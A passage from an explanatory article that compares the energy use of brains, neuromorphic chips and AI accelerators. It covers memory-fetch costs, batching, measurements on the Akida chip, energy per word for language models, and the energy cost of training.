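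The 12.5-picojoule figure also looks out of date. At its peak rating, the Maia 200 uses about 0.6 picojoules per 16-bit FLOP and 0.074 picojoules per 4-bit FLOP. The 4-bit figure is almost the same as the energy Xu and colleagues assign to a synaptic operation. A brain that uses 20 watts for 10¹⁴ events per second uses 0.2 picojoules per event, so their spiking network would use less energy than a brain to deliver a spike.

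### The energy that operation counts leave out

Critics usually say these comparisons leave out the energy a chip uses to fetch synaptic weights from memory. Zhang and Nurmikko acknowledge that memory traffic could account for most of a real device's energy use and reduce the advantage they calculated.

Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, tested an estimate of this kind against measurements. They built a system that recognises spoken commands from sound and lip movements, and ran it on the Akida AKD1000, a neuromorphic chip attached to a Raspberry Pi computer. For the lip-reading part, the operation count implied that the spiking network would use one-thirteenth as much energy as a conventional version.

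They then measured the energy the system used above its idle level. On the lip-reading model, the neuromorphic chip used 4.9 times less energy than the Raspberry Pi's own processor running the same converted network. It used over 100 times less than a laptop's graphics processor, but the laptop was running the conventional version at full precision. On the model that used both sound and video, the chip had no advantage over the Raspberry Pi's processor, using 0.089 milliwatt-hours per inference compared with 0.087. The chip's savings therefore ranged from none to a factor of over 100, depending on the model and on what the chip was compared with.

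The absolute figures differ even more. The estimate based on the operation count was 0.3 millijoules for a whole sentence. The lip-reading model used 0.0165 milliwatt-hours, or about 59 millijoules, for a single inference, nearly 200 times as much. The 59 millijoules include the extra work of the Raspberry Pi, which any real system of this type would also need.

Delimpasis and colleagues traced the poor result for the larger model to how their software divided it. The lip-reading model ran in 5 passes through the chip, while the larger one took 22, and the chip had to be reconfigured between passes. No one could have predicted this from a count of synaptic operations. The formula also includes only an addition for each event, on the assumption that spikes are all or nothing. The chip's neurons send 4-bit values, so each event needs a multiplication as well.

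Spiking networks can be especially wasteful with memory. A conventional chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many inputs at the same time, which engineers call batching. *More than MACs* describes the energy per token as roughly

(mb + k) ÷ b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy for each request's own processing and k is the energy for loading the weights. If k is 100 times m, a request processed alone uses 101 units of energy, and one in a batch of 100 uses 2. A spike arrives at its own time and needs its own particular weights, so there is less opportunity to share the fetching. A brain never has this problem, because each synapse stores its own weight.

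In a simulation of the whole brain, fetching numbers from memory would use far more power than arithmetic. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, the estimates in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* give 2 watts for adding 32-bit numbers and 130,000 watts for fetching them. Storing each weight in 4 bits might reduce the power for fetching to around 8,000 watts, which is still 400 times the brain's total power consumption.

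Engineers can save most of this energy by keeping the weights next to the arithmetic circuits, but this kind of memory takes up a lot of space. The largest cache on Nvidia's H100 holds 50 megabytes. Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate for the brain's synapses is 59 terabytes, which would fill the largest caches of more than a million H100s.

### Comparisons that don't need a multiplier

Some conclusions hold however many FLOPs a synaptic event is worth. The safest ones compare the energy a brain and a computer use to finish the same task, because neither energy figure depends on what a synapse computes.

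People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with 12 language models running on Nvidia chips, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word. By a rough calculation, Kimi K2.5 would also use less, about 0.13 joules per word at Sharma's 10¹² FLOPs per joule. If it fixed a software bug using 100,000 tokens, it would use 6,400 joules, while the brain of a programmer who spent an hour on the same bug would use 72,000.

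The result depends on how much of the brain's energy is counted toward the task. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of it, arguing that a person can't switch off vision or balance in order to talk. A measure of the language circuits' efficiency would count only their share, and if that share were below about 2%, the brain would use less energy per word than Kimi K2.5. The result also depends on batching, because a language model that served one person at a time, as a brain does, would use much more energy per word.

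The brain uses less energy to learn than a large AI model does. At 10¹² FLOPs per joule, the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs that trained Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10¹² joules, around 300 times what a brain uses in 30 years. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used by the whole body, and finds that 25 years of human life take about as much as training a model with 10 billion parameters. But a company can copy a trained model for millions of users, while every person has to learn for themselves, so the model may still use less energy per user.

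The brain's advantage in memory also doesn't depend on how many FLOPs a synaptic event is worth. The largest memory among Olin-Ammentorp's 170 accelerators is 288 gigabytes, about 1/200 of the low estimate for what the brain's synapses store, and the brain stores and uses all of its weights on 20 watts. Even if a synaptic event were worth no FLOPs, a computer that copied the brain event by event would still have to find the right weight 10¹⁴ times a second.
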